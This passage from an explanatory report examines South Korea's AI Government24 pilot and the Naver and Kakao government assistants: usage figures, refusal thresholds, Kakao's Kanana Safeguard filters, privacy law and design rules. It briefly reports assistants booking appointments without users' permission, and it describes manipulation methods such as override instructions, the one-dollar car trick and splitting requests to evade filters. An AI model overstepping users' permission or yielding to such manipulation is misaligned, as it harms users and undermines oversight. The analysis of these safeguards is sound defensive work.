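| Sentence use, people aged 60 and over | 8.7% | Unknown |
| Recommendations that led to the application stage | 54.9% | Unknown |
| Users who left while waiting for an answer | 18.7% | 5.3 million, if this covers all counted users |

### Who counts as a user?

Hwang Gyu-cheol, who heads the ministry's AI government office, told the briefing that people used AI Government24 more than any other government AI service. That may be true, but the service is unlikely to have had 28.48 million different users. That would be more than half of South Korea's population, including children, and well above the number of people who used ChatGPT in February.

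The ministry more likely added up visits. 한 doesn't define "user", but cumulative totals often combine daily counts, so someone who used the service on four days would count four times. If the ministry counted this way, AI Government24 had about 310,000 users a day, which is plausible for a national portal. The ministry also says it masks personal data and deletes it when a conversation ends, which might make it harder to recognise returning visitors who haven't logged in.

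The number of queries also suggests that the ministry counted visits rather than individual people. If every counted user asked at least one question, only about 2 million queries were second or later questions, so at most 7% of counted users could have asked more than once. (The limit would be higher if the total includes people who opened the service and asked nothing.) Individual people would surely search more often than that over three months, if only to correct typos. A single search per visit is much more plausible, but it means that few visits turned into a conversation like the one about pregnancy.

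The total may also include ordinary portal searches. According to 남, AI Government24 shows AI results and conventional keyword results together. If both come from the same search box, someone could type "resident registration certificate", click the conventional result and be counted as an AI user without noticing. This would explain both the huge total and the large share of keywords, but people also type keywords into AI chatbots out of habit, so it isn't proof. The number of people who read or clicked an AI answer would be more informative, but the ministry doesn't appear to have published it.

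Not every query was a request for a service, either. The ministry also found insults, illegal requests and attempts to manipulate the model.

### Why so few people wrote sentences

Press accounts of the briefing differ on what the 93% measures. 한 applied it to queries, but ETNews's *“등본 줘” 말 한마디면 끝* (2026) applied it to users. Queries seem more likely, because each query can be put in one of the two groups, giving 93% and 7%, while one user could type both keywords and sentences. The difference is small in any case, since 7% of queries is about 2.1 million and 7% of counted users is about 2 million.

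Habit probably explains some of the low share. For years the portal worked best when people typed official names, and many users may not have known they no longer had to. Others had no reason to write a sentence because they knew which document they wanted.

If most users were in the second group, the problem that AI Government24 addresses is less common among the portal's users than the ministry's examples suggest. But people who didn't know the official names may have given up on the portal long ago and gone to a community centre instead, so their problems don't show up in its search data. They may need more than three months to find out that the search has changed and try again.

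Even 7% is about 23,000 questions a day. Many probably came from people the old search would have served badly, so AI Government24 could be worthwhile even if nearly everyone else ignores it. Its value depends on how good the answers to those 2.1 million questions were.

Young and old people wrote sentences rather than keywords somewhat more often than average. The ministry attributed this to less familiarity with administrative terms or a preference for explaining their situation. Both explanations are plausible, but teenagers may also be more used to chatbots. The gap is modest, since about nine in ten queries from both groups were still keyword searches. It is unclear how the ministry knew people's ages. If it used logged-in users' accounts, the figures leave out everyone who searched without logging in.

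### Reaching the application stage

The ministry considers the 54.9% figure evidence that the AI helps people get things done as well as giving them information. The figure is encouraging, but someone who reaches an application page may still find that they don't qualify, give up on the form or realise they have the wrong service. 한's report doesn't include the share of people who submitted an application or the share whose applications succeeded.

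The application page may also be on another website. Government24 handles only about a tenth of the government's services. For many of the rest, the AI can at best send people to another agency's website, which may ask them to log in again. The ministry would need data from that agency to know whether they finished applying.

The 54.9% is also a very poor measure of how well the AI handles sentence questions, the task the ministry built it for, because there were so few of them. Assuming every query produced one recommendation, if all the sentence questions had failed, keyword searches would have needed a success rate of 59% to give 54.9% overall. If all the sentence questions had succeeded, keyword searches would have needed 51.5%.

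A comparison with the old search would also help, because someone who types the exact name of a certificate has a good chance of reaching the application page with any competent search engine. The AI has added little if the old search got 50% of people there, but a lot if it got only 30%. The ministry could find out by showing some visitors only the conventional results for a few weeks and reporting keyword and sentence queries separately.

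No later results seem to be public. In August the ministry presented its wider AI strategy to the Cabinet, but 박's report on it contains no new user numbers or accuracy measures for AI Government24.

### Six seconds

In the pilot, many people with a clear purpose gave up if an answer took six seconds or more. 한 gives land and property services and the seal certificate, which confirms that a personal seal is the one its owner registered, as examples of what these people wanted. People looking for benefits they might qualify for were more willing to wait.

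Someone who knows they need a seal certificate can find it through the menus and doesn't need a paragraph explaining what it is. But a person who has just lost a job may not know what help exists, so it is worth waiting ten seconds for a list that might otherwise take an afternoon to put together.

The share who left, 18.7%, may overstate the problem. If the conventional results appeared first, some of these people may have found what they came for by clicking one while the AI was still writing. 한 doesn't report how the ministry treated these cases, how long a typical answer took or how many answers passed the six-second mark.

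The ministry plans to speed up answers for people who know what they are looking for. A faster model would help, but it may be simpler for the portal to link directly to a document when someone types its exact name, and use the language model only for sentences and vague requests. The portal already gets some of this benefit by showing conventional results next to the AI's answer.

### Issuing documents on the portal

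The ministry next plans to let people get documents within the conversation, starting in stages from December 2026, according to 김 (2026), in *12월부터 'AI정부24'로 대화형 민원서류 발급*. AI Government24 is also due to move from a pilot to its formal opening that month, according to 김 (2026), in *[하반기 달라지는 것] AI가 정부 서비스 찾아준다…'AI 정부24' 12월 정식 개통*, published on the same day in June. As of 5 December, there was no public sign that either had happened.

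This month's news reports could easily lead readers to confuse AI Government24 with AI for All, a separate project of the Ministry of Science and ICT. AI for All opens on 15 December and will include a chatbot that helps with government services such as taxation, according to AsiaOne's *South Korea to introduce public AI service on Dec 15, minister says* (2026). Its launch won't mean that AI Government24 has started issuing documents.

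Under the ministry's plan, an AI agent will replace the online form. The user asks for a document, answers any questions and proves their identity, and the agent completes the remaining steps. ETNews reported that people will be able to do this by voice. The first documents will include the resident registration certificate and the land register (토지대장), an official record of a plot of land.

The pilot results support this choice. If most users already know which document they want, better search does little for them, but getting the document without filling out a form could save them time. Providing documents this way would also make the service easier to evaluate, because the ministry could count how many people asked for a document and how many received it.

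The six-second finding is a reason for caution, though, because the land register is a property document, and property services were among those where people were least patient. A conversation also involves several waits, since the agent may have to confirm the document, ask for an address and send the user to authenticate. Three four-second replies would add up to twelve seconds. People may accept that if the form would have taken them two minutes, but someone who orders the same document every month may be faster with the form.

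The form is where users choose what a document shows. Without it, the agent will have to either ask about each option, which makes the conversation longer, or pick a default. 한's account of the plan doesn't cover this.

The ministry also wants to standardise data on procedures across all ministries, partly to reduce invented answers, and to recommend more benefits based on a user's location and interests. It plans a dedicated screen and better voice features for older people. It is still reviewing whether to have the AI analyse certificates that a person already has. For example, if a resident registration certificate shows that three children live in a household, the AI might suggest family benefits without asking.

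## How are wrong answers, misuse and mistaken actions prevented?

Public AI services can fail in three main ways. The AI can say something false, for example by telling a 67-year-old that she can't get the basic pension when she can. A user can make a harmful or manipulative request, such as asking for help with a crime or telling the model to ignore its instructions. Or the AI can carry out a reasonable request wrongly, for example by issuing the extract when the bank needs the certificate, sending the document to the wrong bank, or booking a hall for Sunday instead of Saturday.

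AI products other than the government's services have already caused similar trouble in South Korea. Edaily's *"챗GPT는 아니라던데?" 따지고…'AI 비서' 시켜 무한 전화 민원* (2026) describes a subsidy applicant who cited a chatbot's answer to argue with an official at a Seoul community centre after the official turned back the application because documents were missing. In the same month, Seoul Shinmun reported that AI assistants had tried to book restaurants and hospital appointments without their users' permission.

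### When AI Government24 doesn't answer

AI Government24's main protection against false statements is that it doesn't answer when a question matches the official data too weakly. 한's report on the June briefing doesn't include the threshold or how the system measures a match.

An invented example shows what the threshold does. Suppose 100 people ask questions, and the system scores each match from 0 to 100.

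| Rule | Correct answers | False answers | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| Answer if the score is at least 50 | 81 | 9 | 10 |
| Answer if the score is at least 80 | 58 | 2 | 40 |

Raising the threshold from 50 to 80 prevents seven false answers, but 23 people no longer get a correct one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false answer does compared with no correct answer. If the AI wrongly tells someone that they qualify for a benefit, they waste time on an application, and the agency catches the mistake. Someone wrongly told that they don't qualify may never apply, and the mistake may go unnoticed.

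A refusal does less harm than either, because AI Government24 shows conventional search results next to the AI's reply. This supports a fairly strict threshold. However, refusals probably affect mostly the people the ministry built the service for. The exact name of a certificate matches the official data almost perfectly, while "my husband died and I can't pay the rent" may match several records weakly.

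Even a very strict threshold would let some false answers through. A question can match the right record, but the record can be out of date or the model can misread the income limit in it. The person may also have left out something important, such as a second flat, so an answer that is correct for the question as asked could still be wrong for them.

### Insults, illegal requests and manipulation

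The ministry counters the abuse it found during the pilot with a guardrail, a filter or rule that blocks unsuitable requests or replies before they take effect. 한's report does not include the number of cases, so it is unclear how many of the 30 million queries involved abuse.

Insults do little damage, but manipulation is more serious because the user is trying to override the developer's instructions. Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*, a chapter on its safety filters, describes an American car dealer's chatbot that a user tricked into approving the sale of a car for one dollar, though the dealer never sold it at that price. A similar trick on AI Government24 might produce an embarrassing screenshot of a government service offering a nonexistent benefit, but the March version can't issue anything.

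The Naver and Kakao assistants can act, so manipulating them could do more harm than manipulating a chatbot that only answers questions. The most obvious misuse is trying to get another person's certificate. Conventional software checks identity, so a user who convinces the model that they are their neighbour shouldn't get the neighbour's records, as long as the government's system releases only the records of the person who authenticated. That check protects against this kind of misuse much better than any filter on the conversation.

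### How Kanana Safeguard screens a conversation

Kakao screens its assistant with Kanana Safeguard, a set of three filters that are themselves language models. Kakao (2025) released all three for anyone to use and modify.

- The main model, also called Kanana Safeguard, checks users' messages and the AI's replies for hate, harassment, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and misinformation.
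- Kanana Safeguard-Siren checks users' messages for legal and policy risks: age-restricted content, requests for professional advice, personal information and intellectual property.
- Kanana Safeguard-Prompt checks users' messages for attempts to manipulate the model.

Each filter returns a single code for either "safe" or a particular type of risk, so the check is fast and uses little computing power. Kakao chose language models because people easily got around older banned-word filters, for example by putting a digit in the middle of "bomb".

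Checking only the replies wouldn't be enough either. A user could tell the model to write "apple" instead of "bomb". The reply would then look harmless, but the instruction would be easier to catch.

Kakao warns that a "safe" verdict means only that the text falls outside the listed categories, so a false statement about the basic pension could easily pass. The main model checks for misinformation, but it has only the text of the conversation, not the woman's income or the current pension rules.

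Kakao's launch release doesn't specify whether the AI National Secretary uses all three filters or just the main model. If it uses only the main model, the assistant may have little protection against manipulation. If it also uses Siren, that filter could block legitimate requests, because almost every request for a certificate involves personal information. Kakao would presumably have to adjust or turn off Siren's personal information category.

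The main model also doesn't track context across the messages in a conversation, according to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary on the AI model hosting site Featherless. Someone could therefore split a harmful request into messages that each look harmless.

Kakao faced much the same trade-off as the ministry when it tuned the manipulation filter. It decided that blocking ordinary messages was worse than missing some attacks, so the launch version let more doubtful messages through. Kakao accepted this risk because the main model would check the reply afterwards. That makes sense for a chatbot but is less reassuring for an agent, because blocking a manipulated assistant's reply doesn't cancel a hall it has already booked or recall a document it has already sent.

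### What the filter's test scores measure

Developers often report a filter's performance as an F1 score, which combines the share of harmful messages it catches with the share of blocked messages that are actually harmful. A perfect filter scores 1. If a filter misses harmful messages as often as it blocks harmless ones, a score of 0.95 means five of each mistake for every 100 harmful messages, and 0.80 means 20 of each.

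Two sources besides Kakao report scores for the main model. *ksafeguard-8b* is MarkrAI's page for a competing filter, and *Kanana Safeguard* is a page in Mozilla.ai's documentation for its guardrail software.

| Tester | Material | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kakao | Its own Korean test set | F1 of 0.946 |
| MarkrAI | Harmful-content benchmarks translated into Korean | F1 of 0.77 to 0.80 |
| Mozilla.ai | Four content-safety sets, originally in English | F1 of 0.73 to 0.86 |
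| Mozilla.ai | Two sets of harmless prompts, originally in English | False alarms on 49% and 59% |

All of these tests have weaknesses. Kakao wrote its own test and could have unintentionally made it too similar to the filter's training data. MarkrAI wants to show that its own filter is better, and designed that filter around the same classification scheme as one of the benchmarks. Mozilla.ai has less of a stake in the result, but Kakao trained the filter mainly on Korean. The filter is probably worse in everyday Korean use than 0.946 suggests, but it is hard to tell by how much.

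The false-alarm rates are very high, but the harmless prompts in those two sets were designed to resemble dangerous ones. Most people who ask for a certificate would never trigger the filter. MarkrAI says that Korean filters trained on translated data often block harmless idioms such as "drug gimbap", which means an addictively good rice roll. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) reports that guardrails in general sometimes reject harmless text because it superficially resembles harmful text.

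The filter may also block some of the most important requests to a public service. A woman looking for a shelter may describe violence, and a parent looking for counselling may write about a child's self-harm. Kakao's launch release doesn't describe what users see when the filter stops a message. In these cases, a crisis line's phone number would be far better than a standard refusal.

Making the filter stricter about some subjects than others might also help. A Samsung SDS filter lets operators do this, and it beat Kakao's main model on several benchmarks, according to Featherless' *SGuard-ContentFilter-2B-v1* (2025).

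Kakao has also published safety results for two small Kanana-2 models, which it tested for harmfulness and bias in August 2026. *Kakao's Lightweight Language Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* (Kim, 2026) reported that they got a composite score of 0.70, ahead of similar models from Google and Alibaba. Neither this score nor the filter's F1 scores measure whether the assistant gives correct administrative advice.

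### Naver's filter and the intelligence service

Much less is public about how Naver screens requests. Lee's launch report for DigitalToday describes the assistant's features but no counterpart to Kanana Safeguard. Naver very likely has a filter, since it runs AI products for millions of people, but Kakao's test results don't measure how well it works. The protections Lee describes, such as links to sources, guard against mistakes rather than abuse.

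The ministry also strengthened security for the AI agents through "close consultation" with the National Intelligence Service, according to The Asia Business Daily. The Service, South Korea's main intelligence agency, also oversees cybersecurity for public institutions. The article doesn't report what the Service examined, whether it tested the assistants or what the ministry changed as a result. Its advice may well have made break-ins and leaks less likely, but it probably did little to make answers about certificates more accurate, since intelligence agencies don't normally deal with that.

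### Stopping mistaken actions

Authentication protects against the serious mistake of giving one person's certificate to somebody else. It also gives users a chance to notice and stop a request they didn't mean to make. If a user only asks what a resident registration certificate is, and the assistant takes this as a request for one, it still can't issue the document until he proves his identity.

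But authentication can't show whether the assistant understood the user. To check that, the user needs to see what the assistant is about to do. Under the ministry's November 2026 design standard, users of public AI services confirm important matters themselves. Accounts of the two assistants' launch don't describe a confirmation step.

| Mistake | What could stop it | When it could still happen |
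|---|---|---|
| Another person's certificate | Authentication | Someone else controls the user's phone and credentials |
| Wrong kind of certificate | Confirmation | The user doesn't know which kind the bank needs |
| Wrong recipient | A list of registered recipients, and confirmation | The user deals with two banks, and both are on the list |
| Wrong hall or date | Confirmation, and later cancellation | The user doesn't notice until the day of the game |

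A confirmation step works only if people read it. A generic "Continue?" prompt is almost useless, because most people will tap yes. A specific prompt, such as "Send your resident registration certificate, which lists everyone in your household, to this bank?", would give the man a real chance to spot a mistake. It still wouldn't help much if he had misunderstood the bank's request in the first place.

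Clear confirmation matters more when users speak their requests. The Korean words for the certificate (등본) and the extract (초본) differ only in their first syllable, so speech recognition could mix them up in a noisy room.

Confirmation also matters more for actions that are hard to undo. A user can usually cancel a booking for the wrong hall, at least in Naver's assistant, but can't take back unnecessary family information once a bank's staff have seen it.

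Kim Kyung-hoon, who leads AI safety at Kakao, described plans for risks like these at the company's developer conference on 13 October 2026. Kakao has sorted AI risks into three types, five risks and 12 more detailed ones, and is writing separate test scenarios for them. Kim said that checking what the AI writes is enough for a chatbot, but an agent needs a check at every step to detect whether it has gone beyond what the user delegated. Kakao intends to build these checks and add them to its services as soon as possible, but Kim gave no date.

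Such a check could help catch the assistant exceeding a request, for example by booking a hall when a woman asked only which ones were free on Saturday. If she did ask for a booking, the check might miss one made for the wrong day, because a check that looks only at the type of action would let it through. To catch that mistake, Kakao would have to compare the details of each action with her original words, which is harder, especially if the same model misread them the first time.

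Kim also said that before Kakao releases a service, its safety team identifies risks, the team behind the service makes changes, and the company's risk managers approve the launch. Kim acknowledged that not every service can go through the whole process, and the report on the talk doesn't mention whether the AI National Secretary did. At a meeting held by the media regulator in August, Kim presented Kanana Safeguard, and participants discussed how government and companies should divide the work of protecting users, since technology alone is unlikely to be enough.

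### How often do the services make mistakes?

There appear to be no published accuracy rates or outside tests for AI Government24 or the assistants in Naver and KakaoTalk, and no reports of them giving false advice or sending the wrong document. South Korea's AI Safety Institute, which evaluates some of Kakao's AI services jointly with the company, would be well placed to run outside tests.

The lack of reported incidents is only weak evidence that the services work well. If an assistant issues the wrong certificate, the bank asks for another one, and the customer may blame himself. A false statement about eligibility is even less likely to make the news, because the person who believes it has no reason to complain. At a parliamentary audit in October, a lawmaker raised concerns about this kind of error in AI for All, giving the example of an older person getting wrong guidance on how to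 receive the basic pension, according to 서 and 안 (2026), in *[2026 국감] "모두의 AI 오류 피해 누가 배상하나"*.

Companies in South Korea can already buy tests of complete AI services. 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ "대출 된다"는 AI 오답 잡는다…셀렉트스타의 'AI 안전검사' 현장* describes how the firm Selectstar looks for weaknesses in services that companies use, such as wrongly telling someone they can get a loan. The same approach would suit public services, because it tests the model together with its data and filters.

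The test would have to be fairly large. If AI Government24 answered 300 test questions without a mistake, its true error rate could still be as high as about 1%. At around 23,000 questions written as sentences each day, that is up to 230 wrong answers a day. Ruling out an error rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions without a mistake. The ministry could base the questions on benefit applications that officials have already decided, so that the correct answers are known.

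## What happens to personal data, and which rules apply?

When the man asks Naver or KakaoTalk for his resident registration certificate, the request involves four kinds of information: his words to the assistant, the details that prove his identity, the certificate, and a record that he used the service. Neither company appears to have published a privacy notice specifically for its assistant, although the apps may show one on a consent screen. The table combines what is known about the assistants with Kakao's general policies, which may not fully apply to the pilot.

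| Information | Who receives it | How long they keep it | Use for training or advertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat text and voice | Naver or Kakao | Unknown | Unknown |
| Identity data | The authentication provider and the ministry's system | Kakao Certificate: ten years after the user gives it up. Otherwise unknown | Unknown |
| The certificate | The ministry's system, the digital document wallet and the bank | Unknown | Unknown |
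| Usage records | Naver or Kakao, and the ministry for certificates it issues | Kakao's advertising data: up to a year. Otherwise unknown | Kakao's general policy allows marketing with consent, but it is unclear whether this includes the assistant |

### What Naver and Kakao learn from a request

Naver and Kakao must receive the chat text, because their own models interpret it. The ministry probably receives only the resulting request for a document. Kakao's launch release covers the model and the safety filter, but not how long the company keeps conversations or whether it trains on them. Lee's account of Naver's assistant doesn't cover retention or training either.

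A request can reveal personal information even if the company never sees the document. For example, someone who asks for proof that they receive welfare payments has told Naver or Kakao something about their finances. Someone who asks for several property documents in one week is probably about to move or borrow money.

Employees may read some conversations with AI services. In March 2024 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, recommended that six AI companies, including Naver, tell users clearly about human review, according to Asia Business Daily's *Can AI Company Employees See My Conversations with the Chatbot?* It is unclear whether Naver's staff review conversations with the government assistant.

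Kakao has been more specific about a different product, its Kanana chat app. In 2025 the company planned to train its own model on users' conversations only with their separate consent, Asia Business Daily reported. The article calls this an opt-out, but requiring consent first is more like an opt-in. The same rule would suit the government assistant, but there is no public sign that Kakao applies it there.

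Since May, KakaoTalk users may also have been giving Kakao recordings of their voices. A version of Kakao's general privacy policy from before the pilot allows the company to use personal information to process voice commands and improve voice recognition. If the policy covers the assistant, Kakao might use a spoken request for a certificate to train its speech software.

### Identity data and the certificate

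To verify someone's identity, Kakao collects their name, sex, date of birth, phone number and mobile carrier, along with an encrypted code that lets different services recognise the same person. If the assistant authenticates people with the Kakao Certificate, its digital credential, Kakao keeps several of these details for ten years after the person stops using the credential. This doesn't mean that Kakao keeps a list of the person's official documents for that long.

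Naver and Kakao may never need a readable copy of the certificate, because the ministry's system creates it and the wallet stores it. Kakao's assistant can show users the certificates in their wallet, so it probably receives at least their titles. Once the bank has a copy, the bank's retention rules apply, and the man can't delete that copy by deleting his chat.

The man's wife and children may also appear on the certificate. They haven't agreed to anything in the chat and may not know that the bank has their details.

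### Advertising

According to Kakao's advertising guide, the company estimates people's interests from their online behaviour to personalise ads, which it sends through KakaoTalk channel messages and elsewhere. It keeps activity logs and search history for this purpose for up to a year. The guide doesn't mention the AI National Secretary. The government assistant is also a KakaoTalk channel, but that isn't evidence that its conversations influence ads.

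Users were already suspicious a month before the launch. *If I didn't turn this 'thing' off* (Financial News, 2026) reports that when Kakao changed its terms in February 2026, rumours spread that it would collect the activity logs and usage patterns of anyone who hadn't objected by the 11th, without their consent. Kakao denied that it was collecting too much. It told Asia Business Daily that its privacy policy already covered analysing usage records, and that it would ask for separate consent if new AI services needed more data.

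That answer doesn't explain how Kakao treats data it already collects. A public commitment not to use government requests for advertising or training would settle the matter, but neither company seems to have made one.

South Korea's and France's privacy regulators advise people to check an AI service's training settings and privacy policy before using it, and to turn off chat history if they can (CNIL and PIPC's *Generative AI & privacy* (2026)). Users of the government assistants can follow this advice only if the apps offer those settings and explain which privacy policy applies.

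### Masking and deletion in AI Government24

The ministry has been clearer about its own portal, AI Government24. 한 reported from the June briefing that the portal automatically masks personal and sensitive information when a user enters it, and deletes it as soon as the conversation ends. This applies only to AI Government24, not to the assistants in Naver and KakaoTalk.

The ministry evidently still keeps some of what people write, because officials quoted the 70-year-old's question at the briefing, spelling mistake included, and Hwang Gyu-cheol said that data from the service would help to improve it. The system most likely deletes the personal details and keeps the rest of the question. That would be consistent with the ministry's promise, but users could easily take the promise to mean that everything is deleted.

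Masking works best on information with a fixed format, such as a phone number. It is harder to mask a statement like "my husband died and I can't pay the rent", because the system needs those facts to recommend anything. In a small village, a few such facts could identify someone even without a name.

Masking will also get harder when AI Government24 starts to issue documents. The system will need the user's identity, and perhaps the address of a plot of land, so it can't mask all personal data. The ministry hasn't explained how the current rule will change.

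### What the three laws require

The Personal Information Protection Act applies to the ministry and to both companies. They may collect only the personal data they need, and must use it for a stated purpose, protect it and then delete it. They also need a legal ground, but under certain conditions a contract, a legal duty or a legitimate interest can be enough without consent, according to 차 (2026), in *"매번 동의" vs "고지 후 거부"…AI 시대 개인정보 활용 어떻게*.

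Which rules apply depends partly on whether Naver and Kakao process the data for the ministry or for themselves. A company that works on an agency's behalf may use the data only for that work, and the agency must supervise the company. A company that provides its own service has more freedom in how it uses the data, as long as it has a legal ground. The ministry and the companies don't appear to have published the text of their October 2025 agreements, so the companies' roles are unclear. Kakao might have both roles, acting for the ministry when it passes on a request and for itself when it logs that someone opened the channel.

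The law is also unclear about agents. On 7 December 2026 Song Kyung-hee, who chairs the PIPC, said an agent should access only the minimum information it needs to carry out an instruction (안, 2026, *송경희 개보위원장 "AI 에이전트, 최소한의 개인정보에만 접근해야"*). Accessing more could amount to collecting data beyond what the user agreed to. Song also said some features of agents don't fit the existing rules neatly. The PIPC plans to publish a guide this month explaining how far the current law applies.

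Song's principle could restrict Kakao's plans. The company wants its assistant to recommend services that suit a user's situation before the user asks, which would require more information than issuing one certificate does.

The AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, mainly covers transparency and risk. Providers must tell people in advance that a service uses generative AI, and this duty can apply to state agencies as well as companies. The Act has stricter rules for "high-impact" AI, which includes AI that public bodies use to decide whether someone qualifies for a public service. Providers of these systems must manage risks, be able to explain results and ensure human oversight.

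The March services probably don't count as high-impact. The Naver and Kakao assistants request documents people are already entitled to, and AI Government24 recommends benefits without deciding who gets them. But if an agency let the AI reject applications, the stricter rules would very likely apply. The effect can be similar if the AI leaves out a benefit and the person never applies, though the Act is much less clear about that case.

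The Electronic Government Act gives agencies a legal basis for offering public services through private ones, so the ministry can work with Naver and Kakao. It also lets people ask an agency to send their records directly to certain other bodies, including banks. The Act doesn't set detailed rules for chat assistants, and the companies still have duties under the privacy law.

In July 2026 PIPC (2026) also released guidelines for public bodies on protecting privacy when they adopt AI. 남 reported that an amended law on AI and data-based administration, which took effect on 28 August, directs agencies to use the government's shared AI infrastructure first. Those rules suit AI Government24 better than assistants that run on Naver's and Kakao's own models.

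### Consent every time, or notice and a right to refuse?

The government is also considering whether people should have to consent so often. On 1 November 2026 the ministry and the PIPC held a public debate at Yonsei University in Seoul on replacing prior consent with a notice system, in which people learn how a service will use their data and can refuse at any time.

차 gives the example of an AI assistant that books a restaurant and has to pass the user's name and phone number to the restaurant or a booking platform. Some people think asking for the booking already implies permission. Others want the assistant to ask the user again before it gives the details to another company.

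Supporters of prior consent argue that people should see where their information is going and decide for themselves. Opponents reply that people who face too many consent screens stop reading them, so adding more gives them less real choice. Notice has a similar weakness, because people who miss it or can't find the button to refuse also have little control.

The organisers chose 195 applicants, taking account of age, sex and region, and divided them into 25 groups. Where a service really needs the data, 20 groups favoured notice with a right to stop at any time, and four favoured consent every time, according to *개보위, 연내 개인정보 제도 혁신 방안 마련* (방, 2026). The groups that favoured notice cited convenience and quick responses in emergencies, and insisted on a reliable right to refuse. Those that favoured consent every time feared leaks and misuse and didn't trust companies or AI.

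In an online discussion before the event, 88% of the 1,333 participants said they had clicked through repeated consent requests as a formality, and 94% thought clear notice and a right to refuse mattered more than prior consent.

The percentages are weaker evidence of public opinion than they appear. The participants had applied to spend a Sunday discussing privacy law, so they weren't typical of the public, and they heard two professors explain the limits of consent before their discussions. The groups also discussed data that a service needs, so their answer supports sending a phone number to a restaurant without another consent screen, but not using certificate requests for advertising.

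Notice also works less well for documents. A person can later tell Kakao to stop analysing their usage records, but refusing is useless once the bank has received a certificate.

The debate hasn't changed the law yet. *개보위, 개인정보 '반복 동의' 완화하는 법 개정 검토* (최, 2026) reports that the PIPC plans to announce reforms in December and then seek a bill. The PIPC intends to make the rules for ordinary data more flexible but keep requiring separate consent for sensitive data, such as health and biometric information. For the assistants, a lot could depend on whether a request for a disability certificate counts as ordinary or sensitive data.

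### Who answers when something goes wrong?

Responsibility for a wrong document depends on where the mistake happened. If the register contains the wrong address, the agency that keeps the record has to correct it. If the register is right but the model requests the wrong document, the mistake is Naver's or Kakao's, though the company may reply that the user saw the document's name and approved it.

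Usually the mistake would waste only a few minutes. If the man lost a flat because the right document reached the bank too late, he would have to show that the mistake caused the loss and that somebody was at fault. A claim against the state normally requires that an official acted unlawfully, either intentionally or negligently. It is unsettled how this requirement applies when the mistake came from a private company's model.

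The rules for leaks are clearer. People can claim damages from an organisation that breaks the privacy law, and the organisation has to prove that it wasn't at fault. If Kakao was working on the ministry's behalf, the man could claim from the ministry, because the law treats Kakao like the ministry's employee for this purpose. If Kakao was acting for itself, he would have to claim from Kakao.

The penalties have also become tougher. In July 2026 the PIPC set out a policy allowing fines of up to 10% of revenue for serious or repeated violations, with reductions for companies that invest in security or report incidents quickly, as 안 reported. Since 11 September the law has made chief executives ultimately responsible for protecting personal data and given privacy officers more power, according to 방 (2026), in *700~800명 지정CPO들 '권한' 강화...CEO는 '책임' 강화*. A fine based on revenue could badly hurt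 Naver or Kakao but makes little sense for a ministry.

An investigation would probably be slow. The PIPC aims to finish major cases, which include hacks of major public systems and leaks that affect a million people or more, within 12 months (최, 2026, *개인정보위, 대형 유출 '중요사건'으로 묶는다⋯12·6·3개월 처리체계 도입*). Its cases took 369 days on average in the first half of 2026. It had filled only 31 of its 37 investigator posts and received 432 leak reports in six months, almost as many as in all of 2025. Song has said that more investigators will start early next year.

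Bad advice is the least settled of these problems. Suppose AI Government24 wrongly tells a woman that she can't get the basic pension, and she applies a year late. South Korean law can protect someone who relied on an agency's official position, but no court seems to have decided whether a chatbot's reply counts as one. The ministry could argue that the answer was only guidance and that she should have checked it, though that would be an awkward argument because the service is meant for people who don't know the rules. She would also need to prove what the AI told her, and the deletion that protects her privacy could make that harder.

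The ministry could avoid some disputes by publishing who handles complaints and by accepting late applications from people who can show that an official AI service misled them.

### The November 2026 guideline

On 25 November 2026 the ministry sent central agencies, local governments and public institutions a design guideline for public AI services. The guideline extends the ministry's existing standards for websites and apps, and applies first to conversational services.

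The guideline has four principles:

- public value and inclusion
- transparency and understanding
- safety and protection
- user control and responsibility

Ten practical principles turn these into 29 design standards. Six standards cover the AI's "persona", meaning its role, attitude and tone. The AI has to introduce itself as an AI, explain which tasks it can help with, treat everyone fairly and put administrative terms into plain language. The other 23 cover five stages of use: starting, entering information, waiting while the AI works, checking the result, and correcting it.

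Agencies also receive 99 detailed requirements (80 mandatory and 19 recommended) and 148 points to check. The ministry added sample instructions for AI models and examples of real screens, according to 한.

The ministry's example is a young person who asks the AI to compare housing support programmes. The AI first explains why it needs their place of residence, and they decide whether to provide it. It then shows who qualifies, what each programme offers and how to apply, along with its sources. They can change a condition to see new results.

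This is a good way to handle the data, because the person learns why the service needs their address before they give it. The explanation would be even more useful if it covered how long the service keeps the address. The example doesn't show what happens if the person refuses. A good service might then compare the national programmes and leave out the local ones.

If the AI makes an error or a person doesn't want to use it, the agency has to provide another route or a human adviser. This could help someone who can't pass the phone check or who doubts an answer about their pension.

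The guideline doesn't seem to bind Naver and Kakao directly. The ministry sent it to public bodies, and 한's account doesn't mention the companies. The ministry could still use its agreements with them to require compliance, and it would be odd to hold a village office's chatbot to a higher standard than an official service in KakaoTalk. Even for agencies, the "mandatory" requirements may be weaker than they sound, because 한 doesn't report any penalty for ignoring them.

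The ministry also hasn't yet extended the guideline to AI agents, though it aims to. By February 2027 it plans to add more examples and accessibility standards, such as button descriptions and keyboard controls. For now, the government's most detailed standard suits AI Government24 better than the two assistants that can take actions.

### Ethics standards and the impact assessment

In August 2026 the ministry told the Cabinet that it would introduce ethics standards and an impact assessment for public AI to deal with privacy, security and ethical problems, 박 reported. The ethics standards seem to exist already, because 한 lists "public-sector AI ethics standards" among the documents behind the November guideline, which draws on those standards for values such as transparency and accountability.

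As of early December, there was no public sign that the ministry had introduced the impact assessment or decided which services would need one. Existing laws partly fill this gap. Public bodies must assess the privacy risks of certain large data systems, and the AI Basic Act encourages providers of high-impact AI to assess its effects on people's basic rights. But neither kind of assessment would necessarily test whether a chat assistant gives older people worse answers or sends banks more family information than they need.

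The scope the ministry chooses will matter as much as the timing. If the assessment covers only systems that agencies run themselves, it will include AI Government24 but leave out the assistants in Naver and KakaoTalk.

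## How are more services and apps being connected?

The assistants in Naver and KakaoTalk can complete a task only if a public body gives outside software access to the system that handles it. The ministry arranges much of this access through Digital Service Opening, its programme for offering public services in private apps. Most of the programme doesn't depend on generative AI, since a bank's app can offer a public service through an ordinary button.

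### From an agency's system to a private app

Booking a vehicle inspection shows how the programme works. The Korea Transportation Safety Authority has its own booking service. To let drivers use it in a private app:

1. The ministry selects the service, and the Authority offers it through an API, which could list free dates and accept bookings.
2. The ministry invites companies to apply and chooses which ones may connect.
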